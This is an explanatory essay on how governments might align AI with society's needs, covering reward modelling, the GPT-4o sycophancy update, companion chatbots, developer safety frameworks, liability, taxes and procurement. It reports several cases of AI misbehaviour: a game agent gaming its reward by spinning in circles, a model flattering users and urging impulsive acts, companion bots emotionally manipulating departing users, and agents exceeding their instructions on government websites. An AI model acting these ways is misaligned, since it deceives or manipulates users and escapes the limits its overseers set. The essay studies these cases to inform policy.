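# Government intervention to align AI with society's needs: options and precedents

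## What is the gap between AI objectives and society's needs?

Governments intervene in artificial intelligence (AI) when they use law, public money or official oversight to change what AI systems do or how companies build them. One common argument for intervention is that a company trains an AI system to score well on an objective it chooses, and that objective can differ from the needs of the public, including people who never use the system and had no say in it.

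In this debate, a developer is the company that trains a model, and a deployer puts the model to use, like a bank that uses a chatbot for customer service. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Lawmakers often single out frontier models, though many everyday products run on weaker ones.

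### How a model gets its objective

A developer that wants a helpful chatbot has to choose a measurable proxy for helpfulness and train the model to score well on it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate each one, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's staff shape how the model behaves by choosing the signals and the weight of each.

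Ratings often come from a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, set out the standard recipe. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. The reward model gives each response a score r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the picks according to this formula:

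P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The formula predicts that raters will split evenly between two answers with equal scores, and that they will pick answer A about 73% of the time if it scores one point higher. It uses only the rater's choice, not the reasons for it or any effect on a third person. If raters tend to like long answers, the model learns to ramble, which Stańczak and colleagues give as an example of the problem.

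An AI system can do well on a stand-in objective in silly ways that don't achieve the real aim. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system scored highly by spinning in circles around the targets but never finished the race.

O'Reilly (2023) argues in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* that the problem starts with corporations, which exist to raise profits and will pass that aim on to the AI systems they own. This oversimplifies training, since the signals OpenAI lists are things like accuracy and safety. The argument is still relevant, though, because a company with its own interests chooses those signals.

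### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment that people often confuse. Direct alignment means that an AI system does what the person or company operating it wants. Social alignment means that the system's effects suit society as a whole, including people who neither built it nor use it.

In one example, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the data because he wants unbiased decisions. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased choices. Direct alignment fails because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system for a social network and sets it to maximise engagement, roughly how much people use the site. Political polarisation rises along with engagement, and Mark carries on. Direct alignment succeeds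 because the system does exactly what Mark asked, but social alignment fails.

Korinek and Balwit also describe a version in which the polarisation dismays Mark. The software and the damage are the same, but direct alignment has also failed, because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal. The difference matters for policy because better engineering can help Ted and the dismayed Mark, but if Mark does not care about the polarisation, it only makes his system more effective.

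The effect Mark ignores is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in its price. Externalities can be good. For example, a tool that speeds up scientific discovery may be worth far more to the world than to its developer. Social alignment also doesn't require eliminating every bad externality. Korinek and Balwit think a system that creates a great deal of value may be well worth having even if it displaces some jobs.

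Harm to users is a slightly different problem from harm to others. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a household deciding whether to buy an AI product. If the household expects the product to harm it, it will reduce what it is willing to pay by the amount of that harm, and the developer will lose that revenue. Harm to other households doesn't reduce what any buyer will pay. The price therefore accounts for harm to buyers, provided they understand the risks, but not for harm to others. Economists use the term "internalities" for cases where buyers don't understand the risks, or where weak self-control leads them to act against their own interest. These cases are a large part of the concern about chatbots.

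### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Staff could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

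OpenAI believes that several changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions.

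OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. The company therefore did not get the model it wanted, like the dismayed Mark, which makes this at least partly a failure of direct alignment. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The episode is a fairly weak argument for government intervention, since the company reversed course within days. It better supports the narrower claim that people's approval in the moment is a poor measure of what is good for them, and that even a rich developer with several layers of testing can confuse the two.

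### Companion chatbots

A company has less reason to abandon a target that serves its commercial interest. Companion chatbots offer conversation, and often friendship or romance, so a user who stays longer looks like a satisfied customer.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of raising the breadth and depth of user engagement. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained on those rankings supplied the main training signal. Another model predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes, and the team used it to help select replies for further training. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions that Meta released beat the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Instruction violations also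 fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. By the standard of direct alignment, this is a success. The team filtered its data for safety and privacy, but a week-long test of engagement cannot show whether people are better off after a year of such conversations.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) analysed 1,200 user farewells on six companion apps and found emotionally manipulative replies 37% of the time, according to The Star's *Harvard researchers just documented how AI emotionally manipulates people* (2025). Such replies sometimes raised engagement after the goodbye as much as 14-fold, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). These findings do not show whether anyone trained the apps to reply this way, since a model might also pick up clinging goodbyes from the fiction in its training text.

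Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, lets people talk with chatbots that often imitate celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, alleging that its platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families also sued, some accusing the platform of encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence. The company stopped under-18s from holding back-and-forth conversations with its bots, and in 2026 it agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company, once valued at $1 billion, then found a buyer for its platform at a little over $32 million,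 according to its announcement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

The case is limited as evidence. A settlement does not establish what caused a death, and the lawsuits were not the only stated cause of the company's collapse. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. The evidence that Character.AI aimed at time spent is also indirect. Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models*, a second-hand summary of the company's own tests, reports that new models raised time on the platform by 22% and that users rated 60% more messages as positive. A company that measures time spent probably cares about it, but this does not show that the company trained its models to increase it. The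 case still matters because of the users' age. The assumption that buyers weigh the risks to themselves was never very safe for adults, and it is much less safe for a boy of 14.

### Why nobody can write the whole instruction

Even a developer who sincerely wanted to serve everyone would have to specify what that means in every situation the model might face. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this is out of reach, for much the same reasons that people cannot write what economists call a complete contract, which fixes what each side owes in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall short because the parties do not think of everything, because drafting is costly, and because some of what matters is hard to observe or to prove in court. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward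 designers face the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a faulty reward as normal rather than as a slip.

Yet people do business on incomplete contracts all the time. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she might otherwise have to pay for the breakage, lose her job, or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill the gap in the contract. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries would ignore the vase.

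Adding rewards for measurable results can make overall performance worse. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will teach to the test and neglect creative problem-solving, so a flat salary may work better. Similarly, a developer might improve a chatbot by giving less weight to easily collected signals, such as thumbs-up ratings.

The vase example is weaker now than it was in 2018, because language models learn many norms from their training text and one of them would probably steer the robot around the vase. Stańczak and colleagues think the gap remains, because norms differ between places and change over time. For example, a model trained mostly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic might treat remote work as unprofessional.

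Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the technical conclusion that researchers should build systems that can consult the norms around them. But a model has no wages or reputation to lose, so the penalties that keep the box-carrier careful have to fall on a developer or deployer instead. Customers and employees can impose some of these penalties, and Korinek and Balwit value that pressure. But they think it affects corporations only through the people inside them, so they also want laws.

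Law can fill the gaps before harm occurs, through ex ante rules such as licensing, or afterward, through ex post rules such as liability. The suits against Character.AI were ex post. A judge in such a case knows what happened, which the developer did not know in advance, but the harm is already done. A legislator who writes an ex ante rule may prevent the harm, but has the same trouble as the developer in foreseeing cases. The contract argument therefore supports having some outside institution that can fill gaps as they appear, but it does not support any particular statute, which is also a misspecified objective if it is badly drafted.

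### Who decides what society needs

All this assumes that society has needs which someone could write down, but on many questions people disagree. Suppose three voters are ranking policies on companion chatbots. The first prefers a total ban, then a ban for children only, then no limits. The second prefers the children's ban, then no limits, then the total ban. The third detests identity checks, and so ranks no limits first, the total ban second and the children's ban last. Two of the three prefer the total ban to the children's ban, two prefer the children's ban to no limits, and two prefer no limits to the total ban, so whichever policy is chosen, a majority would prefer another.

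Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that it is general. When there are three or more options, every method of combining individual rankings into a consistent social ranking either violates at least one of a few mild conditions or copies one person's ranking.

Korinek and Balwit reply that a partial ranking is enough. They count a system as socially aligned if its choices never contradict the rankings on which people generally agree. Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should not encourage a child to commit suicide. People disagree about whether an adult should have a chatbot for a romantic partner, and an open society may leave that decision to the adult. Rights similarly protect some entitlements and leave the rest open. Larger groups also tend to agree on less, so a country can usually settle more questions than the world can.

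By default, developers decide the contested cases. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI conceded that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users and said it was exploring ways to gather democratic feedback. Stańczak and colleagues want the public to take part in setting objectives, and O'Reilly wants the people affected by an algorithm to be heard. But a company can consult people and then ignore their answers. Korinek and Balwit point out that even an altruist who misreads what society wants, or fails to notice that it has changed, becomes a dictator if no democratic process can correct the mistake. Legislatures have a better claim to decide because voters can remove the people who write the rules, though Arrow's theorem applies to legislatures too.

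## Why might developers not close the gap themselves?

Few companies want their products to hurt people, and a developer usually knows its models better than any official does. Supporters of state oversight therefore have to explain why developers would leave the public exposed to harms they could prevent. They give four main reasons: some of the harm falls on outsiders, cautious developers lose market share, buyers and officials cannot see the risks, and rivals can use safety research for free. These reasons don't depend on each other, and they call for different remedies. For example, making companies publish their test results might help buyers, but it would not stop a company from harming people who don't buy its products.

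### A test that does not pay

Suppose a company has built a model and will earn 10 from releasing it. There is a 2% chance that the model is harmful, in which case releasing it will do 1,000 of damage to the public. The company can run a test that costs 5 and catches 90% of harmful models. It won't release a model that fails the test.

If the company skips the test, it earns 10. The expected damage is 2% of 1,000, or 20, so society, including the company, loses 10 on average. If the company runs the test, it has a 1.8% chance of finding a problem and earning nothing, so it earns 9.82 on average. The test costs 5, which leaves the company with 4.82. One harmful model in ten still gets through, so the expected damage is 2, and society gains 2.82 on average.

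| Choice | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 |
| Release without a test | 10 | −10 |
| Test, then release if the model passes | 4.82 | 2.82 |

An unregulated company that cares only about profit skips the test even if it knows the odds perfectly, because testing would cost it 5.18 and the 18 of damage that testing prevents would have fallen on other people. These figures assume that the 10 is the model's whole benefit. If users gained much more than they paid, even an untested release could be good for society, but the test would still be worth running unless the total benefit exceeded about 720.

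### Rivals, hidden risks and shared research

A conscientious company might run the test anyway and accept the lower profit, but competition makes that harder. If testing takes time, a rival that skips it could reach customers first and take half the sales. The careful company would then earn 4.91 on average and pay 5 for the test, making a small loss. The public may not gain much from the test either, because the rival's untested model would already be on the market. If both companies care about the public, each would prefer that both test, and a binding rule could ensure that they do.

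The problem of hidden risks is easiest to see if the same damage falls on customers instead of outsiders. Customers who know the odds won't buy an untested model, because it is worth 10 to them but does 20 of harm on average. They would pay about 8 for a model that has passed the test, which leaves the company an average profit of 2.82, so the company can make money only by testing. But this works only if customers can tell whether the company ran the test. If they have to take its word, it can skip the test, save the 5 it costs, and still charge 8. Once customers suspect this, they will stop paying extra for tested models, even from honest companies.

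Officials have the same difficulty, and sometimes the developer does too. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

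Safety research has a different problem, because companies that didn't pay for it can also benefit. Suppose ten companies each spend 5 units on testing their models, and one of them could spend 6 on research that halves this cost for everyone. The research would save 25 in total, but the company that paid for it would save only 2.5, so it wouldn't fund the work. It could keep the method secret, but then the other nine would go without it. Something similar has happened in practice. Anthropic built classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) to block help with biological weapons, and it reports that some other companies then adopted similar ones. This is good for the public, but it reduces the advantage of going first.

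The research argument is probably the weakest of the four. Developers need much of this research for their own products, since an unreliable model is hard to sell. The argument also supports public funding for research more than control over releases.

### When developers choose to test

Guerreiro and colleagues model the argument about outsiders using economic theory. In the latest version of their paper, from May 2026, a single developer sells an AI system to identical households over two periods, the short run and the long run. The system may harm both its users and everyone else, and the harm to others grows as more people use it. Nobody knows at the start how large either harm will be.

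The developer can release the system to everyone at once or first test it on a limited group, which Guerreiro and colleagues call beta testing. A test on a larger group is more likely to reveal something about the harms. In the second period, the developer can release the system widely or withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society and sticks to its beliefs. The developer feels a share of the external harm, χ, which is either 0 (none) or 1 (as much as one household).

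The developer charges the most that households will pay, p, which already allows for the harm they expect to suffer themselves. Let h be the harm that each extra user is likely to do to every person. The developer releases the system to everyone immediately if

p ≥ χ × h, using the developer's estimate of h.

A planner who counts everybody's losses would do so only if

p ≥ (N + χ) × h, using society's estimate of h.

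With 1,000 households, a price of 10 and χ equal to 1, the planner wants a test once h exceeds about 0.01, while the developer wants one only if it thinks h exceeds 10. If χ is 0, the developer never tests, like the company in the numerical example.

When the developer does test, it tends to involve too many people. The number of testers it picks is

κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ.

Here κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer, and α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the chance of an answer rises with the number of users. Λ is the expected future gain from the information divided by the loss on each copy sold today. The developer's Λ is larger than the planner's because the developer is optimistic and ignores most of the harm that the test itself does to outsiders. If α is one half, a developer whose Λ is twice the planner's will test on four times as many people,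 as long as neither reaches the maximum. So developers test too few systems and use too many people in the tests they run.

The two also disagree in the second period. Both would release a system that looks nearly harmless and withdraw one that looks terrible, but in between, the developer releases systems whose expected harm to society exceeds their value to users. The gap widens if users overlook the harm to themselves, because the developer then loses no sales over it.

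Even a developer that agreed with society about every risk would count at most one household's share of the damage, so the gap does not depend only on the assumption that developers are optimistic. That assumption matters more for the choice of remedy, because an optimistic developer will underestimate what it would owe under a tax on future harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the planner's beliefs, so they in effect assume that the planner is right about the risks. Their theory has only one developer, so it leaves out the race between developers. It also assumes that a release can be undone, which isn't true of open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. When a release is irreversible, the planner can only permit or forbid the system. All the harm in the theory comes from customers' use, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an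 era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, warns that developing and testing models inside a company is becoming riskier too.

Some evidence suggests that developers do test voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, to learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues note that when they first presented their work, people often found this kind of restraint implausible. The project fits their theory, in which a developer tests when it is exposed to enough of the harm, but it cannot show whether companies test as often as they should.

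### How companies kept their promises

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including commitments to test models, protect them from theft and label AI-generated content. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each. Two of the researchers scored every company independently, agreed on about three quarters of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

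The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came bottom with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues put down to market incentives. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights, or trained parameters, from theft. The average for that commitment was about 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the average can't be that high if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 67%.)

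Companies did well on what helps sales and badly on what mostly protects other people, roughly as the market-failure arguments predict. Labelling is an exception. It mainly protects people who might otherwise fall for a fake, yet the eight companies that make image, video or audio models averaged 84% on it.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and they have good reasons to keep security details private. Some of them also do little model development, so the commitment on weights hardly applied to them. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing.

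Companies have since made more detailed promises in safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will test for catastrophic risks and limit them. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

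Those standards are demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so technical difficulty explains only part of the shortfall. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They scored documents, not conduct, so a company with a poor framework might still behave well, but an outsider would have trouble telling because the commitments are often too vague to show whether a company has broken them.

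### Anthropic's promise and OpenAI's pause

Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, contained a clearer promise than most. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026 in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

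Anthropic blames "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the catastrophic risks but has not yet matched them. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

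Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This is good evidence that developers feel pressure to race. It is weaker evidence that the race forced Anthropic to ease its restrictions, because the company admits that the situation it fears had not yet arisen, and because the argument serves its interests by freeing it from a burdensome promise. Anthropic also gives other reasons, including ambiguous tests, slow government action and security requirements that no company could meet alone. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Whether or not it did, Anthropic was free to rewrite the promise, so the promise could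 not bind it.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that news of the pause came within hours of a disclosure that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, agents copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

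*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports OpenAI's claim that a pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. The pause was the company's second in three months. The first followed a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI startup. In August, OpenAI described the first as a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals, on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold.

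The pauses are evidence against the strong version of the race argument, which is that competition prevents any company from stopping. But the September pause lasted less than two weeks and came after things had gone wrong. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what counted as safe enough to restart. Lawmakers were also pressing AI companies to slow down at the time, so we can't tell from this episode what OpenAI would have done with no prospect of regulation.

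### Discipline without new regulation

Opponents of new oversight reply that companies already suffer for the harm they cause, because disasters drive away customers and staff. In the numerical example, the company would choose to test if a disaster cost it more than about 288. That is less than a third of the damage to the public, so reputational losses need not closely match the public damage to make the company test.

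Developers sometimes address problems themselves. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. Within months of Anthropic's first safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, which suggests that companies can compete to look safe. Stelling and colleagues cite research showing that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators. OpenAI has also promised to work with other developers on industry standards "with or without government support".

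Existing law adds to this pressure. AI companies are already subject to consumer protection law and can be sued, as Character.AI has been. How well lawsuits deter harm depends on what plaintiffs can prove in court and how much the company can pay.

Reputation deters harm best when everyone can see who caused it. A model that gives slightly better help to thousands of fraudsters may never cause a scandal, even if the total harm is large. The 288 is also nearly 29 times what the company earns from the release. A large company with many products may have that much to lose, but a small one may not.

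Another objection is that a market failure doesn't show that the government would do better. In the example, the test is worth its cost to society only if the chance of harm is above about 0.56%. If the true chance is 0.2%, releasing the model untested is worth 8 to society, and a compulsory test reduces this to 4.78. A regulator that overestimated this risk tenfold would require the test and leave society worse off. Experts disagree about AI risk by at least this much. Guerreiro and colleagues mention Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about the dangers, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks the fears are overblown. They also warn that companies may come to influence their regulator, and that compliance costs could hold back innovation.

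The fair comparison is between an imperfect company and an imperfect agency, but there is little data on it. Wang and colleagues note that most AI policies, voluntary or mandatory, are too recent for anyone to have shown which approach works better.

Governments can also race each other. In September 2026, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" on AI, because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. A US law can stop two American companies from undercutting each other on safety, but it cannot bind a Chinese one. Binding companies in both countries would take an agreement between the two governments. Trump and Xi Jinping took a small step towards one that same week, when they agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety.

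## What instruments does a government have?

A government can require developers to publish information, get permission, or pay for harm, or it can build AI itself. The right choice depends largely on what officials know. A court that awards damages has to work out what happened in one case, while an agency that licenses a model has to judge what the model might do before anyone has used it.

American lawmakers have proposed most of these instruments. *Overcoming the Problems of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Buckweitz and Noam, 2024) reports that by February 2024 there were several hundred bills on AI and about two dozen federal laws, none of which actively regulated it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines the four most common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and audits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,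 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes further and considers partly public ownership.

| Instrument | Effect on a developer's decision | What the state must know | AI example or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Bad practices may cost it customers | Which facts matter and how to check them | The AI Disclosure Act, a 2023 bill to label AI-generated material |
| Registration | It can't legally build or sell a covered model in secret | Which models to cover | A 2023 plan by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley to register sophisticated general-purpose models |
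| Audits | An outsider may catch a false claim | What to measure and which auditors to trust | New York City's law on bias in hiring software |
| Technical standards | It gets an agreed way to build or test | What good practice looks like | The EU AI Act, which relies on standards from two European bodies |
| Licensing | It needs permission before it acts | How safe is safe enough | A 2023 bill by Senators Warren and Graham to license dominant platforms |
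| Bans | It loses the option | That no version is worth the harm | A 2023 bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons |
| Liability | It may have to pay for harm | What happened and who caused it | A 2023 bill to let people sue platforms over AI-generated content |
| Taxes | The taxed activity costs more | How much harm the activity does | A tax on energy-intensive computing, which Guha and colleagues discuss |
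| Subsidies | The subsidised activity costs less | What companies would not do anyway | A US law that funds research on detecting fake images |
| Public purchasing | Safety becomes a condition of a sale | What it needs and whether the product delivers it | Limits on which chatbots congressional staff may use |
| Public ownership | Officials share the decision or take it over | How to build and run frontier AI | A US-led public-private partnership, which Belfield proposes |

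Disclosure rules give information to the public, while registration rules give it to the government. In practice, the categories overlap. Guha and colleagues point out that a law requiring a company to publish its test scores works much like an audit. If officials must review an audit before a model's release, the audit works like a licence. A disclosure rule that is expensive enough to follow will in effect ban small companies.

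### Rules before harm or liability after it

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that should decide between setting safety rules in advance and imposing liability after harm occurs: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

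Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it suits risks that the firm understands better than the state. A frontier developer knows its own training data, test results and unreleased models, which favours liability. But the state knows more about some dangers, such as which foreign governments are trying to steal a model. Belfield expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies against such attackers. Neither side knows the chance of a catastrophe, so comparing what they know gives little help in choosing an instrument for the worst risks.

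The second test favours rules more clearly. The company in the earlier example will earn 10 from a model with a 2% chance of doing 1,000 of damage, and could test the model for 5. If a court would make it pay for the damage, it will run the test only if it has at least 288 to lose. A firm with less would skip the test, because others would bear most of the damage. The largest developers could pay for a lot of harm, but no company could pay for a pandemic. A firm's means can also shrink quickly, as Character.AI's did before its bankruptcy.

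A rich company may still escape suit. Victims of an AI-assisted fraud may never learn that AI played a part, or which model it was, and the developer can blame the fraudster or the deployer. The company in the example would skip the test if it put its chance of having to pay below about 29%, even if it could pay the full 1,000. The incentive to test is weaker still if the company also has limited assets. If it can pay only 500 and has even odds of escaping suit, it expects a disaster to cost it 250, which is too little to make it test. Liability works better when the victim and the product are easy to identify, as in the suits against Character.AI, although those plaintiffs would still have had to prove causation.

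Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts get involved only after someone claims harm, while inspectors draw salaries every year. For frontier AI, however, Belfield argues that regulators could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, which carry out frontier training runs only once or twice a year. Checking those runs would cost little compared with the runs themselves. Checking every model would cost much more, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote.

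By these tests, rules suit harms from a frontier developer that are enormous or hard to trace, and liability suits ordinary harms with identifiable victims. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds that neither instrument alone reduces risk by the right amount, because regulators know too little about the risk, and firms that might escape suit or be unable to pay take too little care. Using the two together is generally better. For example, a rule might require a basic test, while the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to follow up a worrying result that the rule did not anticipate.

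### Taxes and subsidies

Economists' usual remedy for a harmful externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it does to others. Ideally, with such a tax, the state would not have to order any particular precaution. In the example, it could charge the company for the expected damage: 20 for releasing an untested model, and about 2 for releasing one that has passed the test. The company would then lose 10 on average if it skipped the test and gain 2.82 if it ran it. Society would lose or gain the same amounts, so the company's more profitable choice would also be the better one for society.

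The state has to estimate the 2% chance of harm, and it may be wrong. If it thinks the chance is 0.2%, it will charge only 2 for an untested release, and the company will skip the test. If it thinks the chance is 20%, it will charge 200 for an untested release and about 24 for a tested one, and the company will release nothing, even though a tested model would have been worth having. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

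The state could tax damage after it occurs. It would then need no forecast, but the company would act on its own forecast. A company that put the chance of harm at 0.2% would expect to pay only 2 in tax for an untested release. It would keep 8 on average without the test and 4.78 with it, so it would skip the test even if the true chance were 2%. This tax also shares the weaknesses of liability. For example, a bankrupt company can't pay it.

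Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the March 2025 version of their paper. They add that a tax on expected harm can correct the final decision to release or withdraw a system, because the regulator sets the tax using its own estimate of the harm. But it may encourage too much experimentation beforehand, because an optimistic developer overvalues a trial. The regulator could offset this if it knew how optimistic the developer was, but it can't see the developer's beliefs, and the developer has little reason to reveal them.

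They therefore prefer that the regulator make two direct decisions. It first either approves the system or requires a trial with a set number of users, and after the trial it permits or forbids a full release. Financial regulators use a similar method, the "regulatory sandbox", which lets a firm try a new product on a limited group of customers under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set one up in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since followed. The regulator still has to judge risk when deciding whether a trial is worthwhile, but it can make the second decision with better information and without guessing what the developer believes.

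A tax makes more sense where the state can measure the harm, such as pollution from generating electricity for data centres. But Guha and colleagues ask why such a tax should apply only to AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from training a chatbot or making cement, so a general carbon tax would fit the problem better.

Subsidies reward a company for doing something useful instead of charging it for doing harm. The company in the example loses 5.18 by testing, so a payment slightly larger than that would persuade it to test and spare the public 18 of expected damage. To set this payment, the state needs enough confidence that the test is worth the money, but not a precise estimate of the harm. It also needs to know what the test costs, which the company may exaggerate. Some of the money will go to companies that would have tested anyway, and many voters may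 dislike paying companies to avoid harming the public.

The case for grants is stronger when rivals can copy the research. If a method costs 6 to develop and saves its developer 2.5, a grant of a little over 3.5 will get it built, and every other company can then use it. The US law on fake images follows this approach by directing two federal science agencies to support research into detecting them. Subsidies for computing power are meant instead to help universities and new companies compete. They may also speed up the development that a safety rule is meant to slow, so a government should decide whether it wants more competition or slower development.

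### The state as customer and owner

Governments buy a lot of software and can refuse to buy what they don't trust. In June 2023 the US House of Representatives allowed its staff to use only one chatbot, ChatGPT Plus. Buckweitz and Noam report that staff could use it only for evaluation, without sensitive data and with privacy settings on. The Senate allowed three chatbots. These rules were meant to protect Congress's own data, but a large agency could use the same power to demand safety tests before it signs a contract. It could base those tests on its own needs without having to decide what is safe for the whole economy.

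Purchasing affects only developers that want the government's business, and they can sell the state a careful version of their system and everyone else the ordinary one. The state's interests as a customer may also differ from the public's. For example, a defence ministry may want a capability that makes other people less safe.

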